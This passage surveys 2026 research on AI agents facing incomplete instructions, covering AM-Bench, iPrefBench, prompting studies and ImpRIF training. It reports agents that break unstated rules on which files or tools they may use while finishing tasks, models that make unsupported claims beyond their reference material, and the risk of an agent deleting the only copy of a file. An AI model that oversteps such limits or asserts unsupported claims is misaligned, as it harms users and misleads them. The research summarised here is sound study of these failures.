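If losing a needed file would be 99 times as bad as keeping an unneeded one, the agent should keep the file whenever there is more than a 1% chance that someone needs it. If the two mistakes were equally bad, it should keep the file only when that chance is above 50%. The same agent might therefore seem overcautious when tidying a desk but be too reckless to manage someone's backups.

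### Asking, checking and stating

Asking the user works only if the agent notices that something is missing. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AM-Bench* with five models on 48 computer tasks, such as setting file permissions. They removed the goal, the context or the constraints from the instructions, then scored agents on finishing the task and on keeping to the original constraints. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers used runs with complete instructions to estimate how much an answer would have helped.

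| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | n/a |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent that doesn't know the goal soon gets stuck, so it has a reason to ask, but one that doesn't know about a constraint can finish the job without noticing anything wrong. The small estimated gain suggests that agents asked in only about one run in 20 when the constraints were missing.

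In 2,880 runs where the agents weren't given the constraints, no agent both finished the task and kept to them. Many of these constraints were rules about which files or tools the agent could use. A person new to the job might not have guessed them either, so these failures aren't good evidence of a causal mismatch.

Some details can't be inferred or looked up, so an agent has to ask for them. *iPrefBench* (2026) gives the example of booking a table, where past reservations may reveal the user's favourite restaurant but not how many people are coming tonight. The seven agents it tested had particular trouble with such details.

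Stating a constraint is often the simplest solution. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) gave models reference material that answered only part of a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, but adding one sentence that told it to stay within the material reduced this to zero. The same instruction reduced the rate for Llama 3.1 8B from 90% to 6%, but the model then withheld an answer on 7% of the parts the material did cover.

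People can't state every requirement in a prompt, though. Yang, Shi and colleagues found that adding requirements could lower accuracy by 19%, because models had trouble following them all and some requirements conflicted. Choosing which requirements to state, and how to state them, improved accuracy by an average of 4.8% over other methods.

Training can also help models find conditions that a prompt only implies. *ImpRIF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B on instructions whose conditions depended on facts, logic or arithmetic that the model had to work out. The share of instructions it followed completely rose from 21.4% to 57.6% on the paper's own test, and from 44.2% to 57.8% on MultiChallenge, an existing benchmark. These conditions resemble puzzles more than everyday causal assumptions, so it is unclear whether the same training would help an agent remember that the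 car has to be at the car wash.

An agent can also state its assumption and carry on, as some agents in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) did when a research question was vague. A neighbour might say, "I'll water the cactus once a month unless you tell me otherwise," and the owner can correct this before much harm is done. But if an agent states its assumption while deleting the only copy of a file, a correction would come too late.
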